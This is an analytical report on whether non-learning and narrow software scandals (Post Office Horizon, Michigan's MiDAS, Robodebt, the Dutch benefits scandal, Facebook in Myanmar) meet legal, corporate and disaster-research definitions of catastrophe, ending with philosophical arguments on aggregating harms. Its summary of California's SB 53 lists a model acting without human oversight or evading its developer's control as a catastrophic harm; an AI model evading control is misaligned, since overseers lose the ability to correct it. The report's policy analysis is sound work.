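The lawsuit that produced Fraser's judgment ended in a settlement, but legal and funding costs took much of the money. The Post Office and the government then created four separate compensation schemes, two of which have since merged. *Sir Wyn's address after publishing Volume 1 of his final report* criticised "egregious delays" in the largest scheme, which covers people who repaid false shortfalls. More than 300 claims from 2020 were still unsettled in January 2025.

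Fixed offers have sped up compensation. People with quashed convictions can accept £600,000, and many of the others can accept £75,000, without proving how much they lost. Williams noted that some people will have received more than their claims were worth. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, argues that the process has remained slow and adversarial, largely because of the Post Office's own approach.

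By 30 September 2026 the government had paid about £1.73 billion to more than 14,000 claimants and settled 87% of the claims it had received, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The scheme for overturned convictions will close to new claims on 31 July 2027. From November 2026, people who accepted £75,000 but think they lost more can ask for an independent review. A separate scheme for family members is expected to start processing claims in early 2027.

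Some convictions also remain in dispute. In 2024 Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions, but the law did not cover cases brought by the government's benefits department (DWP), which prosecuted about 100 postmasters. The department's reviews of those cases were still moving slowly in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026).

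The inquiry's first volume, published in July 2025, deals with the victims and their compensation. Williams reserved for later volumes the detailed evidence about what Post Office and Fujitsu staff knew. ObiterJ (2025) explains in *Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry* that anyone Williams criticises must first have a chance to respond. In July 2026 the inquiry's website still listed the first volume as its main news.

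Lloyd reports in *Post Office scandal* that the government has also ordered an independent investigation of programs that branches used before Horizon. One of these, Capture, was probably also faulty, according to a 2024 report by the consultancy Kroll.

### How MiDAS turned mismatches and silence into fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS in October 2013. The fullest description of its method is in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a 2020 ruling on whether five claimants could sue two of the agency's contractors:

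1. MiDAS compared claimants' records with what their employers had reported and flagged discrepancies in pay or eligibility.
2. It automatically sent the claimant a questionnaire, with a deadline of 10 days online or 14 days by post.
3. If the claimant did not reply in time, the rules required a finding of intentional fraud. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if the claimant also said that the mistake was unintentional.
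4. MiDAS sent notices demanding repayment and a penalty of two to four times the overpayment. The claimant had 30 days to appeal.
5. If there was no appeal or payment, MiDAS had the claimant's tax refunds seized, and the agency could then take money from the claimant's wages.

Fraud requires intent, but MiDAS had no way to assess intent. It treated failure to answer a questionnaire as proof of fraud, although people had many innocent reasons for not replying. Some had moved, and others had stopped checking their online accounts because they no longer received benefits. The questionnaires could concern payments from years before. The new form also no longer warned people that the agency would treat failure to reply as fraud.

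The agency sometimes spread earnings evenly over several weeks, much as Robodebt did. For example, it recorded Khadija Cole's wages as exactly $733.45 for each of 13 weeks in 2014 and concluded that it had overpaid her by $362 each week. The total came to $4,706, and the agency added a fourfold penalty of $18,824. Cole says she never received the questionnaire. She later admitted fraud in an agreement with the agency while she was bankrupt, so her case does not prove that she owed nothing.

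The $47 million system also had a problem importing data, so it often accused people on incomplete information, according to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*. The agency stopped automated fraud findings in August 2015.

### Michigan's review of the fraud findings

The agency first reviewed 22,427 of 53,633 automated cases and found no fraud in 20,965 of them, an error rate of 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017). This widely quoted figure comes from a partial review. The complete results, in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017), cover 62,784 cases in which the accused had not appealed:

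| How the agency reached the finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All reviewed cases | 62,784 | About 70% |

If the first 22,427 cases all belong to the computer-only group, the agency reversed about 74% of the rest of that group, so the first batch was not representative. The agency reversed 85% of all computer-only findings and still reversed 44% of those involving an investigator. The difference suggests that investigators prevented some errors, but the cases referred to them may also have been stronger.

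The agency counted 49,910 people, some with more than one case. If the roughly 44,000 reversed cases were spread among people in the same way as the rest, they would involve about 32,000 to 35,000 people. The agency said most of these people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. So the error rate applies to accusations of fraud, not to findings of overpayment. A fraud finding could add a $4,000 penalty to an honest overpayment of $1,000.

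The agency was reviewing its own work, which gave it some reason to find fewer errors. It announced refunds of $20.8 million, and prosecutors had already dropped criminal charges against 186 people, WKAR (2017) reported. The state had also profited from the penalties. Its fund for penalties and interest grew from just over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016, and legislators used $10 million of it to help balance the budget, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

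Claimants also sued the agency in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed them to seek damages for violations of their state constitutional rights. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*), an average of about $6,700 each before any legal costs. A separate federal lawsuit against the agency's supervisors failed in 2023 because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law (Justia, 2023, *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

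### Dangerous software or bad administration

Horizon and MiDAS show that software can contribute to severe, diffuse harm even when it doesn't learn from data and has very little capability. A clerk could have done either program's calculations by hand. The harm became severe because the Post Office and the Michigan agency treated the output as proof, and the people they accused could not easily contest it. Postmasters had no access to the records that might explain a shortfall, and claimants might first learn of a fraud finding when their tax refunds were seized.

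The opposing view is that these are cases of bad administration with little bearing on AI. *Governance Lessons From The Post Office Horizon Failure* (2026), by the British law firm Freeths, argues that the problems at the Post Office went much deeper than technology. Its managers could have investigated the complaints, corrected the accounts and repaid the money. In Michigan, a consultant had recommended that an examiner review the software's decisions, but the agency automated them anyway. Steve Gray, a former advocate for claimants who later ran the agency, said in Bridge Michigan's *Michigan changed unemployment rules. Now 648,000 may have to repay benefits* (2021) that the low share of unemployed people receiving benefits was "baked into the system". This view is also consistent with Arkoudas's position that laws should address particular harms whatever technology is involved.

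Michigan's contractors made a similar argument in court, calling automated fraud decisions a "myth" because MiDAS used no artificial intelligence. The judge agreed that MiDAS was "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence", but said the claimants were complaining about rigid rules and inadequate notice, which could harm them whether software or an employee applied the rules.

The software also contributed differently in the two cases. Horizon's faults created some of the shortfalls for which the Post Office prosecuted people. MiDAS mostly applied the agency's rules, which employees could have applied themselves, though probably not to tens of thousands of cases in under two years.

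## How laws, companies and disaster researchers define a catastrophe

Legislators, AI companies and disaster researchers have defined catastrophe, or something close to it, for different purposes. A law on AI incidents must specify when a developer has to file a report, while relief agencies need to know when a community requires outside help. The thresholds range from one death to 10 million, so the harm done by Robodebt or Horizon can fall far short of one definition and easily meet another.

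### The thresholds in California and New York

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, regulates companies that train the most powerful general-purpose models. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that meets three conditions:

1. More than 50 people would die or suffer serious injury, or the damage to or loss of property would exceed US$1 billion.
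2. The harm would arise "from a single incident".
3. In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evade the control of its developer or user.

The model must "materially contribute" to the harm, but it does not have to be the only cause. The law defines twelve terms, including "property", which may be tangible or intangible. It does not separately define "serious injury" or "incident", although much depends on both.

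SB 53 applies only to frontier models, which must be general in design and take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Read literally, the law therefore rules out any catastrophe caused by a narrow system, so its definition can't serve as evidence that narrow systems have never caused one. Its thresholds are still useful for judging narrow systems if one ignores the limit to frontier models and checks whether a harm was large enough and came from a single incident.

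The limit was deliberate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024, partly because smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the large ones it covered. An expert group he then appointed advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, meaning risk beyond what society already accepts from older technologies. According to *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the definition of catastrophic risk follows this recommendation. Legislators wanted the definition to single out new dangers, not old ones such as unlawful debt collection.

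New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a higher threshold for deaths than California's law. The version enacted in December 2025 defined "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or US$1 billion in damages, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Legislators then replaced most of the text. The amended act uses California's definition, including the figure of 50 people and the requirement that the harm come from a single incident (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

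Neither state counts a fall in the value of shares as a loss of property. Without this exclusion, an embarrassing product failure could count as a catastrophe just because investors sold the developer's stock.

### What California removed from its July 2025 draft

An earlier draft of SB 53 would have fitted diffuse harm much better. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a version that differed from the final law in several ways:

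| | July 2025 draft | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| People killed or seriously injured | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | More than US$1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | More than US$1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Origin of the harm | A "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | A "single incident" |
| Models | Foundation models, which are trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks | Only foundation models above the computing threshold |
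| Role of the model | The harm involves a dangerous capability, such as assisting in a cyberattack | The model does one of the three things in the definition |

The two financial tests would often give the same result. Money in a bank account is intangible property, so someone who pays a false debt has lost property under the enacted law too. The tests differ when an agency has demanded money but the victim has not yet paid. Under the draft, a lawyer could have argued that a false debt already damages a person's rights in money, since it exposes them to deductions and debt collectors. An opponent could have replied that an unlawful demand leaves those rights intact. Under the enacted wording, it is harder to identify any property the person has lost at that stage.

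The words "scheme, or course of conduct" matter more because they would have let a court add up the losses of everyone affected by a system such as Robodebt or Michigan's automated search for fraud. Both were schemes in the ordinary sense of the word, and each continued for years under one set of rules. Without those words, a court has to find one incident large enough to pass the threshold.

In its September analysis, the committee says legislators narrowed the bill to address opponents' concerns, partly by "narrowing and refining" definitions. The commentary still uses the old phrase about rights in money, while the summary of the bill uses the new one, so the committee may have seen little difference between the two financial tests.

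### Why a law might require a single incident

Reporting deadlines need a starting point, which gradual harm may not have. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, and the report must include the date of the incident. New York allows 72 hours. If an incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states require the developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. These deadlines are easy to apply to a cyberattack on a hospital, but Robodebt's harm accumulated one letter at a time, and nobody could name the day it became a catastrophe.

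Causes are also easier to trace in a single incident. Investigators can preserve the logs, reconstruct what the model did and ask what would have happened without it. When harm builds up over years, as it did on Facebook in Myanmar, they have to separate the software's contribution from everything else that changed.

Without such a limit, the threshold would also cover almost any popular product. Suppose a product has 500 million users and contributes to one serious injury per million users each year. The total of 500 injuries a year is ten times California's threshold, even though the product may be safer than a bicycle. Drafters can avoid this by requiring a single incident, by setting a much higher threshold for accumulated harm, or by counting only harm with a common cause.

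European Union rules require banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents with the same root cause before judging their severity, according to *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026). The thresholds include more than 100,000 affected clients, a duration of more than 24 hours and losses above €100,000. Robodebt would have passed the first two, since one method of calculation affected about 433,000 people over several years.

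A common root cause is harder to establish for Horizon. The EU rules would presumably count all the cash deliveries duplicated by the Dalmellington fault as one incident. But other faults caused other shortfalls, so the same rules would divide the scandal into several incidents. The Post Office's refusal to investigate connects them all, but that is a management failure rather than a technical cause.

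Gomez and colleagues tested their own criteria for reporting AI incidents on ten cases, some of which involved harm spread over many people. In one, users of the chatbot Grok produced sexualised images of people without their consent, at a peak rate of about 6,700 an hour. Each image, assessed alone, fell below the threshold for serious harm. The case met the criteria only after the researchers grouped the images by common cause.

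Their evidence is limited because there are only ten cases and the classifications depend on judgment. The paper is also inconsistent about severity. It gives the images a combined score of 4 to 5 on a five-point scale in one place, but elsewhere reports that the case did not reach level 4 in any single category of harm. The researchers blame the scale, which has no suitable category for humiliation or distress and no way to add up moderate harm across categories.

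Grouping does not solve the problem of continuous harm. If a report is due whenever harm exists, one is due every day, and the reports soon become meaningless. Gomez and colleagues recommend that regulators set a normal level for such harm and respond to unusual increases, as banks do with fraud losses. This might have worked well for Robodebt. The department went from reviewing about 20,000 cases a year to sending 20,000 notices a week, so anyone monitoring the rate would have seen it rise about fiftyfold before the total harm was known.

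### Thousands of deaths, or millions

AI companies have set much higher thresholds in their own safety policies. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The financial threshold is at least a hundred times California's.

OpenAI's framework does not require a single incident, but one of its five criteria for deciding which capabilities to track most closely has a similar effect. The harm must be instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that people feel it at once or there is no feasible way to put it right. A false debt builds up slowly, and a government can refund it. The deaths and broken families that may follow are irremediable, but they would also have to be numerous enough to count as severe harm.

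Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, used similar figures, describing catastrophic risks as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI model had to cause the devastation directly, and the devastation could not have happened without it. This causal test is far stricter than California's "materially contribute". A system that made a massacre somewhat more likely would not meet it, however many people died. Later versions of the policy rely mainly on what a model could enable people to do, rather than a number of deaths.

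SB 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk as the law defines it. Both companies therefore have to use California's threshold of 50 people as well as their own standards.

Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole use a higher threshold still. In the introduction to *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković set no precise threshold, but they wrote that a disaster with 10,000 deaths or US$10 billion in damage would be too small to count as a global catastrophe, while one with 10 million deaths or US$10 trillion in losses would be large enough. Other researchers have proposed a threshold of the death of a tenth of the world's population, which would now be about 800 million people.

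The UN's fact-finding mission on Myanmar considered an estimate of up to 10,000 deaths conservative. Bostrom and Ćirković used the same number as an example of a disaster too small to count as a global catastrophe. They wanted a category for events that affect the whole world, which can exclude a genocide in one region, but they did not mean that 10,000 deaths are unimportant.

### The European Union's serious incident and the OECD's AI disaster

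The EU's AI Act has a much lower threshold, because its definition of a "serious incident" is meant to bring individual failures to a regulator's attention. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, quote the version that the European Parliament adopted in March 2024. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it "directly or indirectly leads to" any of these outcomes:

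- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A single death meets this definition, and so does a breach of fundamental rights in which nobody dies or loses money. It is the only legal definition discussed here that clearly covers discrimination by the Dutch risk-classification model. Gomez and colleagues object that a developer would struggle to detect such a breach in its own data, because someone would first have to work out which obligations apply and what counts as infringing them.

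A serious incident under the EU's AI Act need not be a catastrophe. The Act uses a separate term, "systemic risk", for larger-scale dangers, and applies it only to the most capable general-purpose models. Like SB 53, it therefore has no category for a narrow system that does damage on a very large scale.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, does have such a category. In a paper written for it, Perset and Aranda propose three levels of actual harm. An AI incident is an "event, circumstance or series of events" in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. It becomes a serious AI incident if, for example, someone dies or human rights are seriously violated. An AI disaster is a serious incident that also disrupts the functioning of a community or society and that "may test or exceed its capacity to cope, using its own resources". Its effects can be immediate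 and local, or widespread and long-lasting.

Perset and Aranda included the words "series of events" so that smaller incidents could add up to a serious one. They count psychological harm as harm to health, and financial harm as harm to property. The OECD's definition avoids several of the limits that exclude Robodebt from California's. It has no numerical threshold, does not require a single incident, and clearly covers mental illness.

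It is difficult to decide whether these scandals disrupted a community beyond its ability to cope. Australia, the Netherlands and Britain could all afford to compensate the victims without foreign help, so none of the scandals exceeded a whole country's capacity. But Perset and Aranda also count people who share a characteristic or an activity as a community. Postmasters fit this description, and perhaps welfare recipients do too. Many postmasters could not pay the false shortfalls or defend themselves in court, and they depended on outside funding to sue.

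The wording is also loose. A disaster "may test or exceed" a community's capacity to cope, and almost any serious harm to many people will test it. All the welfare scandals could therefore qualify if testing is enough, but the definition is much stricter if the harm must exceed that capacity. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* doesn't settle the matter, because it describes the definitions as proposals that leave governments free to decide which incidents and hazards to address.

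### Disasters that develop slowly

The OECD based its definition on the work of disaster researchers, who have long dealt with harm that has no clear beginning. *Disaster*, from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, defines a disaster as a "serious disruption of the functioning of a community or a society". The disruption can happen at any scale, but it must result from hazardous events combined with people's exposure, vulnerability and capacity, and there must be human, material, economic or environmental losses. The UN General Assembly adopted this terminology in February 2017.

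UNDRR distinguishes sudden-onset disasters, such as earthquakes and chemical explosions, from gradual, slow-onset ones such as drought, rising sea levels and epidemic disease. It also recognises that the effects of frequent disasters can accumulate or become chronic. Almost everyone would call a severe epidemic a disaster, even though no single incident kills most of its victims. The general meaning of "disaster" therefore does not require a single incident, although that requirement suits some laws.

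Coping capacity is less central to the UN definition than to the OECD's. UNDRR mentions it only in the notes, where it says that a disaster may test or exceed a community's resources and may therefore require outside help. The main condition is disruption, which helps exclude harm that is severe for individuals but leaves community life largely unchanged. For example, hundreds of thousands of Australians received unlawful debts, but the schools, shops and hospitals in their towns kept working.

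When a definition depends on capacity to cope, the same loss can be a disaster in a poor country and not in a rich one, because the rich country can pay for repairs. That makes sense for an agency that sends aid, but not for someone trying to judge how dangerous a technology is. Such a definition also assumes that the authorities will use the resources they have. Australia had the capacity to cope with Robodebt, since the government could have returned the money at any time. Instead, it kept collecting debts for years from the people who needed help.

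Myanmar is a clear case of disruption. The army burned villages and drove most of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine out of the country, and the survivors depended on aid in Bangladesh. Yet the UN's terminology on disaster risk excludes armed conflicts from human-induced hazards because other bodies of law deal with them. Strictly, then, the case may fall outside the UN's definition for a reason unrelated to its severity. The OECD's definition of an AI disaster does not exclude armed conflicts.

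### Robodebt and the billion-dollar threshold

Robodebt is a good test of California's financial threshold because it is the only one of the five cases with court-approved totals for both the money demanded and the money collected. The government unlawfully demanded A$1.763 billion and collected about A$751 million.

These amounts have to be converted into US dollars, and the exchange rate changed during the scheme. It is easiest to calculate the rate at which each amount would equal US$1 billion:

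- For the money demanded, 1 ÷ 1.763 = 0.567. The total passes the threshold if one Australian dollar is worth more than 56.7 US cents.
- For the money collected, 1 ÷ 0.751 = 1.33. The total passes only if one Australian dollar is worth more than US$1.33.

From mid-2015 to late 2019, an Australian dollar was worth roughly 67 to 81 US cents. The demands therefore came to US$1.18 billion to US$1.43 billion, and the collections to US$0.50 billion to US$0.61 billion. At 75 cents, a typical rate for the period, the demands were US$1.32 billion and the collections US$0.56 billion. At every rate in the range, the demands exceed the threshold but the collections do not.

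The enacted law counts damage to property or its loss, so the money collected is the better measure. Even that may be too high, because some of the people who paid had in fact been overpaid, although victims also lost more than the money they repaid. Adding the two settlements, of A$112 million and A$475 million, to the A$751 million collected gives A$1.338 billion, which would pass the threshold if an Australian dollar were worth more than 74.7 US cents. But the settlements covered legal costs and official misconduct as well as financial loss, so this total does not measure lost property.

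Robodebt might also pass SB 53's threshold for deaths and serious injuries. The royal commission knew of three suicides, far fewer than 50, but a court might count severe psychiatric illness as a serious injury. Nobody has measured how many people the scheme made this ill, but if it were only one in 8,000 of the 433,000 people with unlawful debts, there would be 54 victims.

The single-incident requirement is a much bigger obstacle. About 794,000 debts made up the A$1.76 billion, an average of roughly A$2,200 each. Even if all 20,000 notices from a whole week had led to an average debt, the total would have been A$44 million, or US$33 million at an exchange rate of US$0.75, which is about 3% of the threshold.

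The ordinary meaning of "incident" is closer to an event than to a cause. Insurance law offers a useful comparison, because policies often limit how much an insurer pays for one event. In *Axa v Field* (1996), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, distinguished an event, which happens at a particular time and place, from a cause, which can be a continuing state of affairs. On this view, Robodebt involved hundreds of thousands of events with one cause, the government's decision to automate income averaging. Someone could still argue that the decision was the real incident, and a California court would not have to follow a British insurance case.

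Robodebt might have passed the financial threshold under the July 2025 draft, which counted the scheme as a whole and might have treated the A$1.763 billion as damage to rights in money. Its software would still have been outside the law, because it was not a foundation model.

### The five cases against the definitions

The table compares each case with each definition, regardless of whether the software counts as AI or whether the law applied at the time. The SB 53 column also covers the RAISE Act. It is based on the size of the harm, whether the harm came from a single incident, and the model's contribution. It leaves out the three kinds of conduct, which lawmakers wrote with frontier models in mind. The table omits the global-catastrophe threshold because all five cases fall far below it.

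| Case | SB 53 | OpenAI's severe harm | EU serious incident | OECD AI disaster | UN disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | No: hundreds of thousands of separate debts | No: known harm is too small | Yes: at least three deaths | Arguable: recipients could not cope alone, but Australia could | Doubtful: society kept functioning |
| Dutch benefits scandal | No: many separate decisions over years | No: no evidence of thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Yes: the model discriminated unlawfully | Arguable: families could not cope, and the state struggled to repair the damage | Doubtful: society kept functioning |
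| Facebook in Myanmar | Not shown: enough deaths, but the feed's contribution is unproven | Not shown: enough deaths, but the feed's contribution is unproven | Arguable: an indirect link is enough, but its strength is unknown | Not shown: the disruption qualifies, but the feed's contribution is unproven | Disruption qualifies, but the UN excludes armed conflict |
| Horizon | No: separate shortfalls and prosecutions | No: too few known deaths or grave injuries | Yes: unfair trials violated basic rights | Arguable: postmasters could not cope alone, but Britain could | Doubtful: society kept functioning |
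| MiDAS | No: separate cases, and losses too small | No: far too small | Probably: penalties without fair notice | Doubtful: Michigan could repay the money | No: little disruption beyond the people accused |

The clearest reason to exclude MiDAS is the size of the harm. The $20.8 million in refunds and the $20 million settlement add up to about 4% of California's financial threshold, and the total would still have been too low if every victim had received several times as much.

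The harm from Horizon may be large enough to meet California's threshold of US$1 billion in property loss. The £1.73 billion paid in compensation is well over that amount, because the pound has never been worth less than a dollar. But the compensation also covers imprisonment and distress, and some people received more than they had lost, so the loss of property alone may have been smaller. Courts also convicted about 1,000 people, and a wrongful conviction is not a death, an injury or a loss of property. If the victims had lost only their freedom and reputation, none of the harm would count towards California's thresholds.

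The Dutch scandal has the same problem, since the loss of a home or the removal of a child does not fit California's categories well. Its monetary size also depends on the number of victims, which is disputed. At the minimum payment of €30,000 each, the 43,000 recognised victims would receive €1.29 billion. If NRC's sources are right, about 24,000 victims would remain, and they would receive about €720 million. At US$1.10 to the euro, only the first amount exceeds US$1 billion. The 5,500 victims known to have gone through a check triggered by the model would receive €165 million. These amounts are payments to victims and do not measure what they lost.

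Myanmar fails to qualify for a different reason from the other four cases. The violence itself would count as a catastrophe under both California's and OpenAI's definitions. Even at Médecins Sans Frontières's minimum estimate of 6,700 killings, a single day of the campaign could exceed California's threshold of 50 deaths, and the total meets OpenAI's threshold of thousands. But the feed's possible contribution built up over years, and nobody has shown how many of the deaths it accounts for.

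### Where the claim of a clean record holds

The claim that narrow systems have caused no catastrophe is easiest to defend against these five cases under the global threshold. Even if Facebook's feed had caused every death in Myanmar, the total would be about a thousandth of the 10 million deaths that Bostrom and Ćirković gave as an example. The claim also holds under Anthropic's 2023 wording, because no case involved devastation on the scale it describes that would certainly not have happened without the software.

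The four cases of false debts and accusations are too small to count as catastrophes under OpenAI's definition, so the claim holds for them. Myanmar is the only possible exception. Anyone who relies on this definition therefore has to argue about whether the algorithm caused the harm in Myanmar, and cannot dismiss that case as too small.

California's thresholds give the claim weaker support. They exclude Robodebt, Horizon and the Dutch scandal mainly because the harm did not come from a single incident. That condition makes sense for a law with a 15-day reporting deadline, but it is less relevant to someone reviewing a technology's past record, who can count the victims afterwards without a deadline. Anyone using the single-incident definition for such a review would need a separate reason why harm matters less when it comes in many small parts.

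The EU's definition of a serious incident is too broad to define a catastrophe, because it covers a single fatal collision involving a self-driving car. The claim would be false under that definition, but the word "catastrophe" would no longer separate the worst harms from ordinary accidents.

The OECD's definition is the most serious challenge to the claim, because it is meant for disasters and still allows harm to be widespread and slow. The Dutch scandal is the best candidate under this definition. The risk-classification model learned from data, so it counts as AI, and the data protection authority ruled that its use of nationality was discriminatory. If the affected families count as a community, and an indirect role in part of the harm is enough, then a narrow system has already contributed to an AI disaster. On a stricter reading, the Netherlands had a grave scandal that it could manage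 with its own resources.

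## Whether many smaller harms add up to a catastrophe

Calling Robodebt a catastrophe because the government unlawfully demanded A$1.763 billion means adding up losses that fell on about 433,000 people. Adding up harms to different people to compare totals is called aggregation, and philosophers disagree about when it is legitimate. Their arguments only partly apply here because they are mostly about whom to help when it is impossible to help everyone, not what counts as a catastrophe.

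### Parfit's Harmless Torturers

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argues that an act can be wrong even if nobody can notice its effects. He imagines a thousand torturers with one victim each. Each torturer turns a switch a thousand times. No single turn makes a difference the victim can notice, but together the turns cause severe pain. Parfit then changes the case so that each torturer presses a button that turns every victim's switch once. The victims suffer as much as before, but no torturer makes any victim's pain noticeably worse.

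Parfit thinks it would be absurd to conclude that these Harmless Torturers do nothing wrong, and he considers two explanations of why they act wrongly. One is that each torturer adds slightly to the pain of a thousand people and so causes a great deal of suffering in total. This explanation assumes that pain can get worse by an amount too small to notice.

He defends the assumption with another example, in which a thousand people can each add a pint of water to a cart shared equally by a thousand thirsty men. Each pint gives each man another thousandth of a pint. Suppose that a man who has already drunk a tenth of a pint cannot notice that extra amount. If thirst could never ease unnoticeably, the 101st pint would not relieve his thirst, nor would any later pint up to the thousandth. A full pint would then relieve his thirst no more than a tenth of a pint does, which is plainly false. Anyone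 who still denies that thirst can ease unnoticeably has to give up the rule that lets us chain these comparisons.

The other explanation is that each torturer knowingly belongs to a group that together causes severe pain. Parfit prefers to rely on this explanation because it is less controversial. Many people think a torturer who came to work alone and pressed the button once would do nothing wrong, though Parfit is inclined to disagree.

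Every victim in the example suffers severely and only the contributions are small, so it does not show that many small harms make a large one. It does fit what happened to individual Robodebt recipients, who could face a demand, a 10% penalty, deductions from their benefits, a debt collector and the loss of a tax refund. The person responsible for any one of these steps might have thought it minor. Parfit's group explanation applies best to officials who had read the legal advice, since it requires people to know what they are contributing to. The explanation does not show that 433,000 moderate losses are equivalent to one enormous loss.

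The example also resembles Facebook's possible role in Myanmar. If the feed made people more hostile, it probably did so through thousands of small changes in what they saw. Parfit's argument is a reason not to dismiss these effects as trivial, but it is not evidence that they occurred.

Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Mistakes in Moral Mathematics*, applies the problem to the Chernobyl explosion and the Bhopal gas leak, which allegedly did slight, unnoticeable harm to many people besides those they killed or made ill. Even a disaster with a definite time and place can therefore cause diffuse harm that a death toll leaves out.

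### Taurek's refusal to add losses

John Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, denies that losses to different people add up. He imagines owning a drug that can save either David, who needs all of it, or five strangers, who each need a fifth. If he had no special connection to any of them, he would flip a coin, which gives each person a 50% chance. He would do the same for fifty strangers instead of five.

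Taurek's reason is that no single person suffers the combined harm. When five people die, each loses one life, and the other four deaths do not make that loss greater. Likewise, mild headaches in many people do not add up to a migraine for anyone. He is willing to call an outcome worse for someone, but not simply worse.

On this view, no single person suffered the A$1.763 billion loss. But by the same reasoning, an air crash that kills 300 people is 300 separate losses. California's threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries also adds up harms to different people, as does any definition of catastrophe based on a death toll. Taurek's argument therefore can't justify counting the crash as a catastrophe while excluding Robodebt.

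Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, examines one step in Taurek's reasoning. Suppose we can save either one stranger's life or another stranger's arm. Taurek argues that the second stranger would be allowed to save his own arm, and that we must be allowed to do whatever he may do. Parfit asks whether he and we differ. One obvious difference is that the arm is his, and people may be entitled to give their own losses extra weight without bystanders having to do the same. Muñoz (2022), in *The Many, the Few, and the Nature of Value*, finds Taurek's central idea "radically baffling" but tries to make sense of it by exploring whether the value of people's lives depends on context or has several dimensions, and so does not add up like the value of coins.

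Taurek makes an exception for public resources. In his example, a volcano threatens an island with many people at the north end and a few at the south, and a Coast Guard captain can reach only one group in time. Taurek accepts that the captain may have a duty to save the larger group. The ship belongs to everyone, and people who did not know where they would be in an emergency could all have agreed to this policy because it gives each of them the best chance of rescue.

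A benefits system is also a public resource, and people who did not know whether they would ever need it would have good reason to reject a method that produces false debts. But Taurek says the agreement breaks down if people already know where they live, because the minority in the south gains little from the policy. Similarly, Australians with steady salaries could know that income averaging would probably never hurt them, while casual workers bore most of the risk. Someone who accepts Taurek's view can therefore condemn Robodebt as unfair to each recipient without adding up their losses or calling the result a catastrophe.

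### Harms of comparable weight

T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), takes a position between adding up all harms and refusing to add them at all. Bertram (2006), in *Philosophers and the World Cup*, quotes Scanlon's best-known example. Equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. His injury will not get worse if the rescuers wait an hour for the match to end. Scanlon thinks they should rescue him immediately, however many people are watching. Bertram doubts that most people would agree.

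Some philosophers say that many smaller harms can together outweigh a greater one only if each is serious enough to be "relevant" to it. Kelleher (2014), in *Relevance and Non-Consequentialist Aggregation*, gives the example of paraplegia, which is serious enough that curing 1,000 people of it could outweigh saving one life. Curing half-hour headaches could not outweigh saving a life, however many people had them, because a headache is too minor to be relevant. Kelleher is not certain that anything other than strong intuitions can support this distinction.

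*On Limited Aggregation* sets out a precise version by Alex Voorhoeve, called Aggregate Relevant Claims:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help.
2. Claims compete if it is impossible to satisfy them all.
3. A claim is stronger if the person would gain more from help, or would be worse off without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim.
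5. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, with stronger claims counting for more.

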